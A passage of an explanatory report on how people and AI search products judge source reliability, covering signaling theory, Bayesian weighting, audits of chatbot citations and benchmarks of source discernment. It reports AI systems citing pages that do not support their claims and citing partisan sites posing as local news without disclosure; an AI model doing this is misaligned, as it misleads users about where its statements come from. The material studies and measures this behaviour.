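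Two vague words can still be informative. Suppose a manufacturer wants customers to overestimate its product's benefit by 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It says "weak" when the benefit is below 30 and "strong" when it is above. Customers who hear "weak" will guess 15 on average, and those who hear "strong" will guess 65. If the benefit is exactly 30, the manufacturer wants them to guess 40, which is equally far from both guesses, so it gains nothing by changing the word. It prefers "weak" for lower scores and "strong" for higher ones, so it has no reason to lie. But if it wanted customers to overestimate the benefit by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from its choice of words. A model might similarly read "43 percent more effective" on a manufacturer's website as a claim that the product has some benefit.

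The manufacturer in this example wants only moderate exaggeration, but many sources want the same thing, such as maximum sales or clicks, whatever the truth is. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, such a sender can be informative only if all the messages it sends serve it equally well. A publisher that cares only about clicks will always use the headline that attracts the most, so the headline will carry no information. If the sender's interests are completely opposed to the reader's, the reader can learn nothing from the sender's unsupported statements.

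These results apply when lying carries no penalty and nobody can check the claims. In another group of models, sources can withhold information but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two groups as opposite ends of a range. Most publishers are somewhere in between, because a lie can get them sued or damage their reputation. A link to a research paper moves a page towards the end where sources can't falsify information, since anyone can check whether the paper supports the claim.

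When sources can't falsify information, readers can learn a lot by assuming the worst about anything missing. Suppose several capsule companies have each tested their product. The company with the best result publishes it. Customers assume the others did worse, so the company with the second-best result publishes too, and so on until only the worst result remains hidden, which customers can then guess.

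Readers can infer a bad result from a company's silence only if they know it ran a trial. Otherwise, a company that has never run a trial looks the same as one that has hidden a bad result. Public registers of clinical trials help because they can show that a trial took place even if nobody published the result.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between sources could replace this kind of scepticism. They found that a sophisticated reader who knows which facts to ask about and what each source wants may not need competition. For a naive or poorly informed reader, competition generally isn't enough. It can make up for much of the reader's lack of knowledge or sophistication if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, but in other situations the reader needs both competition and scepticism.

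Gentzkow and Kamenica, summarising the same line of work, say that readers learn everything if some source wants the truth known, whatever it is. That condition is easy to meet in an election, where each party wants voters to hear about the other's failures. It may not hold for beetroot capsules. If the capsules don't work, the companies that sell them won't want to say so, and manufacturers of cheap blood pressure tablets may not think it worthwhile to publicise it. A model that finds ten pages in favour of the capsules and none against should consider whether anyone would have paid for a page against them.

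A reader who knows a source's bias can't always correct for it. Gentzkow and colleagues contrast two kinds of distortion. If an outlet adds the same amount to every figure, a reader who knows the amount can subtract it. If the outlet sometimes reports bad news as good, the reader can't tell which good news is real and can only trust all of it less. A sceptical model can still learn the truth from an interested source if it can reverse the distortion, check the evidence, or find another source that would gain from exposing a falsehood.

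### Guesswork, topics and records

The 0.60 and 0.30 for the tabloid are invented, and a real system would have to guess them too. But only their ratio matters, and a rough range is often enough. If the tabloid's ratio is between 1.3 and 4, its report raises a 20 percent belief to between 25 and 50 percent, and the model should call the claim unconfirmed across that whole range. If the agency's ratio is between 8 and 30, its report raises the same 20 percent belief to between 67 and 88 percent.

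A system can also estimate the ratio from an outlet's checked record, but it has to adjust for how often such claims are true in general. Suppose 33 percent of a tabloid's stories about miracle remedies turned out to be true, which is odds of 0.5. If one in five such claims in circulation is true, the odds before anyone printed them were 0.25, so the tabloid's ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2. If half of all football transfer rumours were true, the same ratio would give the tabloid a 67 percent success rate on transfers, and it would look twice as accurate without being any more careful. This method is limited because the share of true claims in circulation is hard to measure.

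The arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o became more confident when the evidence came from a more credible source, but not always more accurate. In Shao and colleagues' tests a year later, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated the probabilities almost perfectly. However, the question stated how reliable the reports were and how closely they were related, which web pages don't.

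Reliability also varies by topic, so one ratio for a whole newspaper will often be wrong. The rule allows a different ratio for every claim, but there isn't enough data to estimate each one. Suppose 80 percent of a newspaper's checked stories held up, but only one of its three checked stories on nutrition did. Three stories are too few to rely on alone, but they shouldn't be ignored. One common compromise is to treat the general record as if it were a number of extra nutrition stories, for example ten, with eight of them accurate. That makes nine accurate stories out of thirteen, or 69 percent. As the system checks more nutrition stories, the general record matters less.

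The most serious objection to weighing motive is that it may add nothing once a source's record is known. If an outlet has a long record on the same kind of claim, under the same owner and with the same income, that record already reflects any effect of motive on its accuracy. A model that lowered its trust again because the outlet sells advertisements would count the same fact twice. The objection holds for well-checked sources, so motive should count for little with them.

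But few websites have such a record. For the rest, motive is weak evidence of what the record would look like. Motive also helps when incentives have changed, as when a chain buys a television station or a publisher starts to pay its writers by the click. And it indicates the direction of likely errors, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show. The capsule company could be right in 95 of 100 blog posts because 90 of them are about recipes, and all five errors could be about whether the capsules work.

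## Which sources do AI search products cite?

When people ask AI search products for expert knowledge, about half of the links in the answers lead to blogs, social media posts and company websites. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected 761,495 such links in a dataset called CiteTrace and compared each linked page with the sentence that cited it. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2 percent of the links, companies 21.1 percent, official institutions such as government agencies and universities 17.5 percent, forums and wikis 13.5 percent, news articles 9.9 percent and research papers 8.8 percent.

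The researchers took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a family of websites where people answer each other's questions. They used 400 from each of 28 communities, including law, medicine, home improvement and travel. They chose communities where a good answer takes expertise, somebody has a commercial reason to distort it, and the person asking has a real decision to make. Bad sources are probably more common for such questions than for questions about football scores.

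In March and April 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They asked for an accurate and comprehensive answer but stated no preference for any kind of source. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each link came from a suitable type of source, whether the page supported the claim, and whether the page's purpose fitted the question. On samples of 200, its labels mostly agreed with those of human annotators. Only 5.1 percent of links failed the purpose test, so the other two tests matter more.

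### Judging a page by its type

Seo and colleagues score a page's suitability from 1 to 5 based on its subject and type of publisher. In medicine, an official institution or a research paper gets a 5, a news article a 3, a company a 2, and a blog or forum a 1. In programming, forums get a 5 because programmers rely on them, and in everyday subjects such as cooking, a blog gets a 4. A hundred specialists, ten for each subject, gave similar scores.

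Links that scored 1 or 2 count as unsuitable. They made up 27.1 percent of links overall, 38.3 percent in medicine, law and finance, and 21.1 percent in the other subjects.

This score doesn't depend on whether the page is accurate. A cardiologist's careful blog post gets a 1, while an outdated page from a health ministry gets a 5. The capsule company's post about beetroot would get a 2, even though it links to the trial. The news agency and the tabloid would both get a 3 if each article names its author. News articles score at least 3 in every subject, so a tabloid article never counts as unsuitable in the audit.

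These categories also don't show how a publisher makes money. "Blog and social media" covers both a video channel funded by advertising and a retired engineer who writes for free. Companies supplied a fifth of the links, but only 2.5 percent of all linked pages existed mainly to promote something. None of the audits described here sorts links by the publisher's source of income, so they can't show how much AI products rely on attention-funded sources.

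The researchers' software couldn't read the pages behind 37 percent of the links. It had the most trouble with forums and blogs, many of which block automated visitors, so the true share of blogs is probably higher than 29.2 percent. The researchers therefore call their failure rates lower bounds. But the software also skipped PDF files, many of which are official reports or research papers, so the missing pages could bias the suitability figure in either direction.

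### Links that don't contain the claim

For 24.5 percent of citations, the linked page didn't contain the claim, and for another 6.1 percent it contained only loosely related material. The paper's abstract says these 30.6 percent "distort their sources", which is slightly different from what the researchers counted. Links passed the test even if the answer exaggerated what the page said (7.1 percent) or contradicted it (1.1 percent). If those count as failures too, 38.8 percent of links lacked full support.

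Some of the failures are less serious than they sound. One question was about the share of infected people who don't become seriously ill with Covid-19. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 percent did not die, and linked to a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge classed the claim as fabricated because the page doesn't contain that percentage. But the page includes estimates of 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections, from which GPT-5 had correctly calculated the percentage without explaining how.

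AI search tools have long given wrong links. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight of them excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Some linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original article. Each query asked for one known article, so the error rate isn't comparable with CiteTrace's figures.

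### Better sources, worse links

The providers with the most suitable sources had the most links that didn't support the claim:

| Provider | Unsuitable type of source | Claim not supported by the page |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.7% | 43.8% |
| xAI | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 30.5% | 28.2% |
| Anthropic | 31.3% | 12.9% |
| Google | 31.4% | 31.9% |

Of GPT-5's links, 41.8 percent went to official institutions and 5.3 percent went to blogs. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 linked to official institutions 12.8 percent of the time and to blogs 31.8 percent of the time, but its sentences matched the linked pages far more often than GPT-5's did.

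Official pages may be harder to cite. A blog post often answers the question in a sentence that a model can repeat, while an official page may have a table that the model has to work out the answer from, as GPT-5 did with the CDC's figures. The researchers' software also kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, so it would have missed a claim near the end of a long government report.

The method may have exaggerated the contrast. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers tested the last two sentences before each link, one of which might be unrelated to the link. For Anthropic, they tested the block of cited text that the company's software returns with each link. In the paper's example of a faithful Claude citation, this block repeats the page almost word for word. If the block usually contains words copied from the page, Claude's links would pass the test almost automatically.

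The trade-off is also less general than the paper suggests. Perplexity, Anthropic and Google have nearly the same share of unsuitable sources, yet their shares of unsupported claims range from 12.9 to 31.9 percent. The pattern depends mostly on OpenAI and partly on xAI. It also doesn't appear to hold for individual links, because links failed all three tests together about as often as expected by chance. So there is little reason to think a product with better sources has to misreport them more often.

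### Why the provider matters more than the model

Models from the same provider had similar results. The provider accounts for 96 percent of the differences between the ten models in suitability and 88 percent of the differences in support for claims, probably because a provider's models share a search system. If that system returns mostly blogs, even an excellent model has to choose mostly among blogs, though it can still describe them accurately.

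Perplexity's two models fit this explanation. Its reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, left 18.0 percent of its claims unsupported, compared with 34.1 percent for the standard model. Its sources were no better, since 31.5 percent were unsuitable, compared with 30.0 percent for the standard model. xAI's reasoning model, however, did no better than its standard model on either test.

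The model still has some influence over which sources are cited. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini both use OpenAI's search, but 8.0 percent of GPT-5's links were unsuitable, compared with 14.3 percent of GPT-5 mini's. Seo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of searching from those of writing because the companies keep their search systems private. A provider might also train all its models to prefer official websites, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from a search system that favors them.

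The 96 percent applies only to differences between the models' averages. Links vary much more within each model's answers, and the choice of model explains only about 4 percent of the variation in suitability among individual links. Switching providers would probably change a user's sources more than paying for a larger model from the same provider, but either way the user would still get a mixture of good and bad pages.

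### Ninety-six percent of answers

The paper's abstract puts the share of users who encounter a misleading citation at "up to 96%", while the introduction puts it at "up to 90%". The detailed results support the 96 percent figure, but for answers rather than users. The share of answers with at least one faulty link ranged from 71.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1 percent for the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers didn't measure how many users saw those links or believed the claims.

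The figure also depends heavily on how many links an answer contains. Only 13.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's links failed to support the claim, but it gave nearly 13 links per answer, and 62.9 percent of its answers contained at least one such link. A product could improve this score by showing fewer links, without finding better sources.

### Opposite rankings

GPT-5 also came first in SourceBench, in which Jin and colleagues compared 12 systems on 100 questions, ranging from shopping advice to matters of debate. The systems returned 3,996 pages. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on the eight criteria, using examples from 45 pages that two graduate students had graded. GPT-5 scored 89 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83. Google's ordinary search results came seventh, ahead of all three of its Gemini models, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro came tenth with 79.

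Apart from GPT-5, all the systems scored within about five points of each other (a quarter of a point on the original scale), which is too close for their order to mean much. One of the researchers is also affiliated with GenseeAI, which makes the search tool that came third.

SourceBench gives its highest marks for accuracy to pages whose claims cite government, university or scientific sources, so the capsule company's post might do well for linking to the trial but lose marks for neutrality. CiteTrace would reject the post because it is a company page about medicine. Ten of the 12 systems got their lowest SourceBench score on layout, the criterion that covers intrusive advertisements. This suggests that they often send readers to cluttered pages.

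Jin and colleagues also tested how far a good model can make up for a poor search tool by connecting two DeepSeek models, a reasoning model and a simpler one, to the AI search tools that had scored highest and lowest. With the worse tool, the reasoning model's sources scored 76 and the simpler model's 70. With the better tool, the reasoning model's scored 74 and the simpler model's 76. In one shopping question the researchers traced step by step, the reasoning model noticed that the results ignored some of the buyer's requirements and searched again. These results are more favorable to reasoning than those of Seo and colleagues, though the best tool in the experiment was GenseeAI's own.

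*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite ranking. The study asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, American politics and local matters. It judged sources mainly by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers, and left out unrated sites. By this measure, 86.3 percent of Perplexity's sources were credible, against 80.0 percent for Alibaba's Qwen Chat, 75.2 percent for GPT-4o and 71.4 percent for GPT-5.

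Part of the reversal may come from testing different versions of GPT-5. Seo and colleagues used OpenAI's interface for software developers, while Vykopal and colleagues used the ChatGPT website. On the website, GPT-5 determined automatically whether to think before answering, and did so in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those 58, 85.8 percent of its sources were credible, almost the same as Perplexity's share, compared with 69.8 percent in the rest. Thinking may not have caused the difference, since the model determined when to do it. GPT-5 also cited about 20 sources per conversation on the website, compared with about six per answer in CiteTrace.

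Most of GPT-5's weaker sources were mediocre, and only 2.0 percent had a low rating, compared with 2.3 percent for GPT-4o and 0.7 percent for Perplexity. But 15 percent of conversations with GPT-5 included at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5 percent for Perplexity. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

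The user's wording had little effect on how often the assistants cited low-rated sources. Vykopal and colleagues asked about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who believed it. GPT-4o showed the largest difference, with low-rated sources making up 1.8 percent of its sources for the checker and 2.7 percent for the believer, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The claims came from fact-checking articles, which made the search easy. Fact-checking sites supplied between 16 percent (Qwen Chat) and 35 percent (Perplexity) of the links.

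Vykopal and colleagues also found that GPT-5's sources supported 84.5 percent of its factual statements, a much higher share than Seo and colleagues found in CiteTrace. But Vykopal and colleagues accepted support from any source the answer cited, while CiteTrace checked whether each link's own page supported the claim. GPT-5 may often have found the right page and attached the wrong link. That makes a sentence harder to check, but it is less serious than inventing the claim.

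### Partisan sites in election answers

Newer models have replaced the ones that all three studies tested. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a more recent audit in Politico. The audit tested seven chatbots on questions about American elections and looked for websites that resemble local newspapers but belong to political networks.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of 168 chatbot answers cited at least one partisan news site. Only one answer identified the site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 percent. Copilot, Perplexity, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI were in between, but their exact order is uncertain because there were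 only about 24 answers per chatbot.

The prompts involved 12 particular sites, so the audit probably overstates how often such sites appear in election answers generally. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. This gap may not reflect a political bias in the chatbots, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more.

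The NewsGuard analysts warn that voters are receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). Their count of citations doesn't measure how often the answers repeated such talking points, or whether anyone believed them. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits if people think chatbots choose their sources badly.

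NPR, the American public radio network, found a similar problem a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a close race for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting them, so a search system can apparently filter out at least some of these sites.

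NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 articles, all about McCann. Even if all the articles are accurate, they are poor evidence that his plan is more detailed than his opponent's.

### Foreign propaganda in chatbot answers

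An August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard was much more encouraging. They turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into 30 questions and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots recognized that the premise was false.

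*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, perhaps partly because they have to appear almost as soon as the results do. The comparison with search engines is a little unfair, because a list of links can't correct a false premise unless one of the linked pages does.

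NewsGuard has little to gain from finding that chatbots handle propaganda well, so this finding goes against its interest. The September audit supported NewsGuard's business, but its main finding is a count of links that others can check, and NPR's October test is consistent with it.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits asked about different subjects, and each had its own definition of a problem:

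| Audit | Questions | What counted as a problem | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Expert questions from 28 forums | Wrong type of publisher for the subject | 27.1% of links |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Claims that fact-checkers had investigated | Low-rated source | 0.7–2.3% of rated links |
| NewsGuard, September | American elections | Partisan site resembling a local newspaper | 48.2% of answers |
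| NPR, October | Close House races | Network posing as local news | About half of ChatGPT's answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August | False stories from three governments | Answer spreads the falsehood | A minority of chatbot answers |

Some of the gap arises because the share of answers that cite a partisan site can be far higher than the share of links that lead to one, even for the same product. If one link in 16 led to a partisan site and such links were scattered at random, nearly half of all answers with ten links would contain at least one.

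The studies' definitions matter even more. CiteTrace would count the Kalamazoo Beacon as suitable if GPT-4o-mini classed its articles as news. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, a site that new would probably have no rating and so not be counted. SourceBench would mark it down for hiding its owner but might still give it a reasonable overall score. A product with a low failure rate in one of these studies may therefore still cite fake local newspapers.

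Citing a page is also different from endorsing it. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, an answer that links to a Russian propaganda site to show where a false story came from would count against the assistant. The same link would not count against it in the August test, which looked at what the answer told the reader. The September audit counted links, as Vykopal and colleagues did, but also checked whether the answer disclosed the site's politics, which a reader would need to know.

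The difference in subject probably explains most of the contrast between the propaganda and election tests. When a false story about a war becomes well known, journalists and fact-checkers write about it, so a chatbot can reject the story without knowing anything about the site that spread it. Few people write about a House candidate's plans, especially where local newspapers have cut their political coverage, and what a partisan site publishes about the candidate may be true. A chatbot then has no contradictory report to find and has to judge the publisher. On these tests, chatbots were much better at judging claims than publishers, even when the Beacon's list of articles would have shown that it covered only one candidate.

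## Do models know which sources are reliable, and do they act on it?

When ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon on a Michigan election, it may have had no information about the site. Or it might have rated the site poorly if asked, but not used that judgement while writing its answer. In the first case, the model needs information about publishers, while in the second it needs different training or instructions.

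For practical purposes, a model knows which sources are reliable if its ratings of them match experts' ratings. It acts on that knowledge if reliable sources change its answers more than unreliable ones do. Researchers call this behavior source discernment.

### Rating a site from its address

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only a site's web address and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site. The 2025 version covers 7,523 news sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. It compares the models' ratings with a composite of six expert lists, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

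The average correlation between a model and the experts was 0.50. This roughly means that for two sites picked at random, the model and the experts would agree on which was more credible two times out of three, compared with one time in two by chance. GPT-4o scored highest at 0.55. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 0.45, lower than the much older GPT-3.5 at 0.50.

The models' ratings agreed with each other (average correlation 0.79) far more than with the experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned from much the same text. Asking a second model to confirm a rating therefore probably adds little independent evidence.

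Within each company's range, larger models more often declined to rate a site, mostly when the site was unpopular. Only 41 percent of the sites were rated by all nine models. Declining is the right response to an unknown source, like an F in the Admiralty Code, but smaller models guessed more often. The researchers checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that models had rated some sites they couldn't identify and others they had confused with something else. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Among the sites that models did rate, though, ratings were not clearly less accurate for obscure sites than for famous ones.

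The errors also had a political direction. For 2,683 sites, Yang and Menczer knew whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more. Relative to the experts' ratings, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more favourably than right-leaning ones, while GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant difference. When the researchers told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites instead. Telling them to identify as Independents brought their ratings closest to the experts'. This comparison uses the experts as a neutral baseline, so it can't detect any slant they share with the models. But the effect of the assigned roles doesn't depend on the experts being neutral, and it suggests that a chatbot adapted to its user's politics might also change which newspapers it treats as reliable.

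### Reputation or reading?

A search-using model normally sees some of a page's text as well as its address. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models recognised between 85 and 97 percent of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets. Llama 4 Maverick called 35 percent of them unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32 percent. The models made this mistake most often with right-leaning outlets.

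Homepage text improved the models' accuracy surprisingly little. On a common measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may rely more on associations from their training text than on evaluating what the outlet publishes. They call the resulting appearance of judgement "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge in which plausibility replaces verification.

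It may be reasonable for a model to rely on an outlet's reputation. An outlet's record is a better guide to its reliability than its homepage, and careful human readers also trust Reuters partly because of what other people have said about it. But reputation doesn't help with a site that appeared last month. The model then has to go by how the site looks, and the words that models gave to explain their ratings are not reassuring. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 often mentioned "local news" as a mark of a reliable site, but the partisan networks in the NewsGuard and NPR audits imitate local news. For unreliable sites, the models often picked out words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state", though serious political newspapers use the first two every day. These explanations are only indirect evidence of how a model reached its rating, since the reasons it gives may have had little to do with the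 result.

Loru and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with 50 Italian volunteers. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the outlet was reliable. On 27 Italian sites, the agents identified every unreliable outlet but misjudged many reliable ones, while the volunteers did about as well as chance. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently ranked openness about ownership and funding in their top three, but the volunteers often put it last.

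The agents rank criteria much as professional fact-checkers do. Their ranking is the closest either study comes to measuring whether models consider how a publisher makes money. But ranking a criterion highly is easier than applying it, and an agent that calls most outlets unreliable will catch the bad ones whatever criteria it uses.

### What happens when a source disagrees with the model

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Learn2Discern to test whether models use what they know. The researchers ask a model a question with a numerical answer and record its reply. Then they tell it that a named news site gives a particular figure and ask for an updated answer.

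The figure is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so four claims out of five are false. The questions range from general knowledge to details few people would remember, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. The 132 real sites fall into six equal groups, one for each combination of three levels of popularity and high or low reliability. Reliability is based on the same composite of expert ratings that Yang and Menczer used. The researchers assigned claims to sites regardless of reliability, so they could measure the effects of the source and the claim separately. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models.

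They judged the models by three principles, which they call axioms:

- Source discernment: a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. The score is the correlation between the size of the change and the reliability of the site.
- Truth discernment: a model should change its answer more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth.
- Correct defence: a model that already has the right answer should keep it. The score is the share of correct answers it keeps when the source gives a false one.

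For truth discernment, the researchers calculate how much a claim would improve the answer:

$$I=|P_1-T|-|C-T|$$

Here $P_1$ is the model's first answer, $T$ is the truth and $C$ is the claim. Suppose the model's first answer is that Africa has 50 countries, when it has 54. Adopting a claim of 53 would reduce the error from 4 to 1, so $I$ is 3. Adopting a claim of 40 would increase the error to 14, so $I$ is −10. The score is the correlation between $I$ and the size of the change. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, large majorities agreed with all three principles.

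These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Source discernment was close to zero for all 13 models, with a highest score of 0.06. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both effects were tiny, with overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. In this test, the models responded mostly to the number they were given and little to which source supplied it.

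Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did score significantly higher on source discernment than their smaller versions, but only by 0.02 to 0.03, and GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o. Truth discernment rose in all four comparisons between an older and a newer model. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can reason about whether a figure is plausible but can't work out a newspaper's record that way.

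Models also used outside claims best on subjects where their own answers were already most accurate. That is unfortunate because they need the web most for questions they can't answer themselves.

### From rating to using

In one prompt, the researchers told the model to rate the source's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its new answer, and to change its answer more for reliable sources. This let them test in the same trial whether the model could recognize reliable sources and whether it acted on its ratings. The models' ratings correlated 0.41 with the experts', slightly lower than in Yang and Menczer's study. The size of the changes correlated 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but only 0.089 with the experts'.

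The models' ratings are mediocre, and the models only partly follow them, even when explicitly told to. The 0.46 may also overstate how closely they follow them. If a model's rating were the only link between a site's real reliability and the model's reaction, the correlation between those two should be very roughly 0.41 times 0.46, or 0.19, but it was 0.089. The prompt showed the claim before asking for the rating, so a model could have rated a site lower because its figure looked wrong. Army captains had similar trouble judging a source separately from its report. A designer could avoid this problem by asking for the rating before showing the model the claim.

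The researchers tried four prompts in addition to the plain question:

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Reason before answering | Improved two of the measures related to truth |
| Reliability | Rate the source, then change the answer accordingly | Improved source discernment, to 0.089 |
| Bayesian | Combine the earlier answer with the new evidence, according to the source's reliability | Improved source discernment but worsened truth discernment |
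| Defence | First decide whether the earlier answer was correct | Improved the share of correct answers kept |

The Bayesian prompt backfired because the models changed their answers too much and gave up more correct ones. Telling a model to treat something as evidence apparently encourages it to change its answer, whether or not the evidence is good. The reliability prompt was more useful, but 0.089 is still very low. At that level, if two sites made the same claim, the model would shift its answer further for the more reliable site about 53 times in 100.

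The wording "a site said the answer is" resembles hearsay, which a model might sensibly ignore from any source. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In one version they told the model that it had searched the web and verified what the site said, and in the other they presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed near zero in both.

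### When the source shouldn't matter

Low source discernment isn't always a mistake. If someone says that 7 times 8 is 54, it makes no difference whether they read it in a good newspaper or a bad one. Bayes' rule shows when a reader can ignore the source. Suppose a report from a good newspaper multiplies the odds of a claim by 9, and the same report from a poor one multiplies them by 1.5. If the claim had an even chance of being true, the good newspaper raises the probability to 90 percent and the poor one to 60 percent. If the claim had only a 0.1 percent chance of being true, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.15 percent, and the reader should reject it either way.

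An ideal reasoner should therefore pay most attention to the source when it can't check the claim, and almost none when it can. For this reason, the Learn2Discern scores make the models look slightly worse than they are. The model's first answer was correct in about 36 percent of trials, and an ideal reasoner that was sure of those answers would not have changed them for any source, which would have lowered its source discernment. The main score also compares changes in answers to very different questions, some about percentages and some possibly about millions of people. The difference in units alone would keep any reasoner's score far below 1.

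The researchers' second measure avoids the problem with units. It compares pairs of trials that have the same question and the same distortion of the true answer, and counts how often the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site. A tie counts as half. An ideal reasoner that never abandoned a correct answer might score about 0.8. The 13 models scored 0.51 or 0.52, and chance is 0.50.

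Checking the figure also doesn't explain why most of the models ignored the source. If they had checked it, they would have moved towards true claims and resisted false ones, but truth discernment was also close to zero for many of them. When a model started with a wrong answer and changed it, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1 percent of all trials against 21.3 percent). The explanation fits GPT-5 best, since it kept 92 percent of its correct answers and had the highest truth discernment, at 0.22. But a model that could usually tell whether the figure was right would score far higher.

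Two of the axioms are also harder to satisfy than they sound, because they depend on the truth, which the model doesn't know. A model that guesses the right figure by luck should still defer to a good source that contradicts it, but that would count as a failure under correct defence. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on correct defence and learn nothing from the web. Source discernment is the only one of the three axioms that a model could follow without knowing the right answer.

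Some of the false claims in the test were three times the true figure, and an ideal reasoner might treat claims that extreme the same way whichever site's name was attached. For example, New York State has 62 counties. If someone said a respected newspaper had put the number at 186, a sensible reader would suspect a misquotation before doubting the newspaper or the number 62. The versions with search results should have made misquotation less likely, but they made no difference.

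People mostly use search-using models for questions whose answers neither they nor the model can check from memory. For example, neither can work out from general knowledge how forty volunteers in a trial responded to beetroot capsules. Unless the model opens the researchers' paper, it has to rely on whoever reported the trial.

### Government agencies, newspapers and strangers

Early work on how models handle conflicting pages mostly ignored who published them. Wan and colleagues (2024) studied how relevance and style affect which evidence models accept. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) points out that that study didn't examine who the evidence came from.

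Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models (ones anyone can download) from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They invented both the facts and the sources so that the models would have no prior information about either. Each model received two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality. One table might come from the civil registry of a fictional town and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. The model then had to choose between the two answers.

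The researchers first measured how likely the model was to give each answer when neither table had a source. They then added the sources and measured the change:

$$SP=P(A\mid \text{with sources})-P(A\mid \text{without sources})$$

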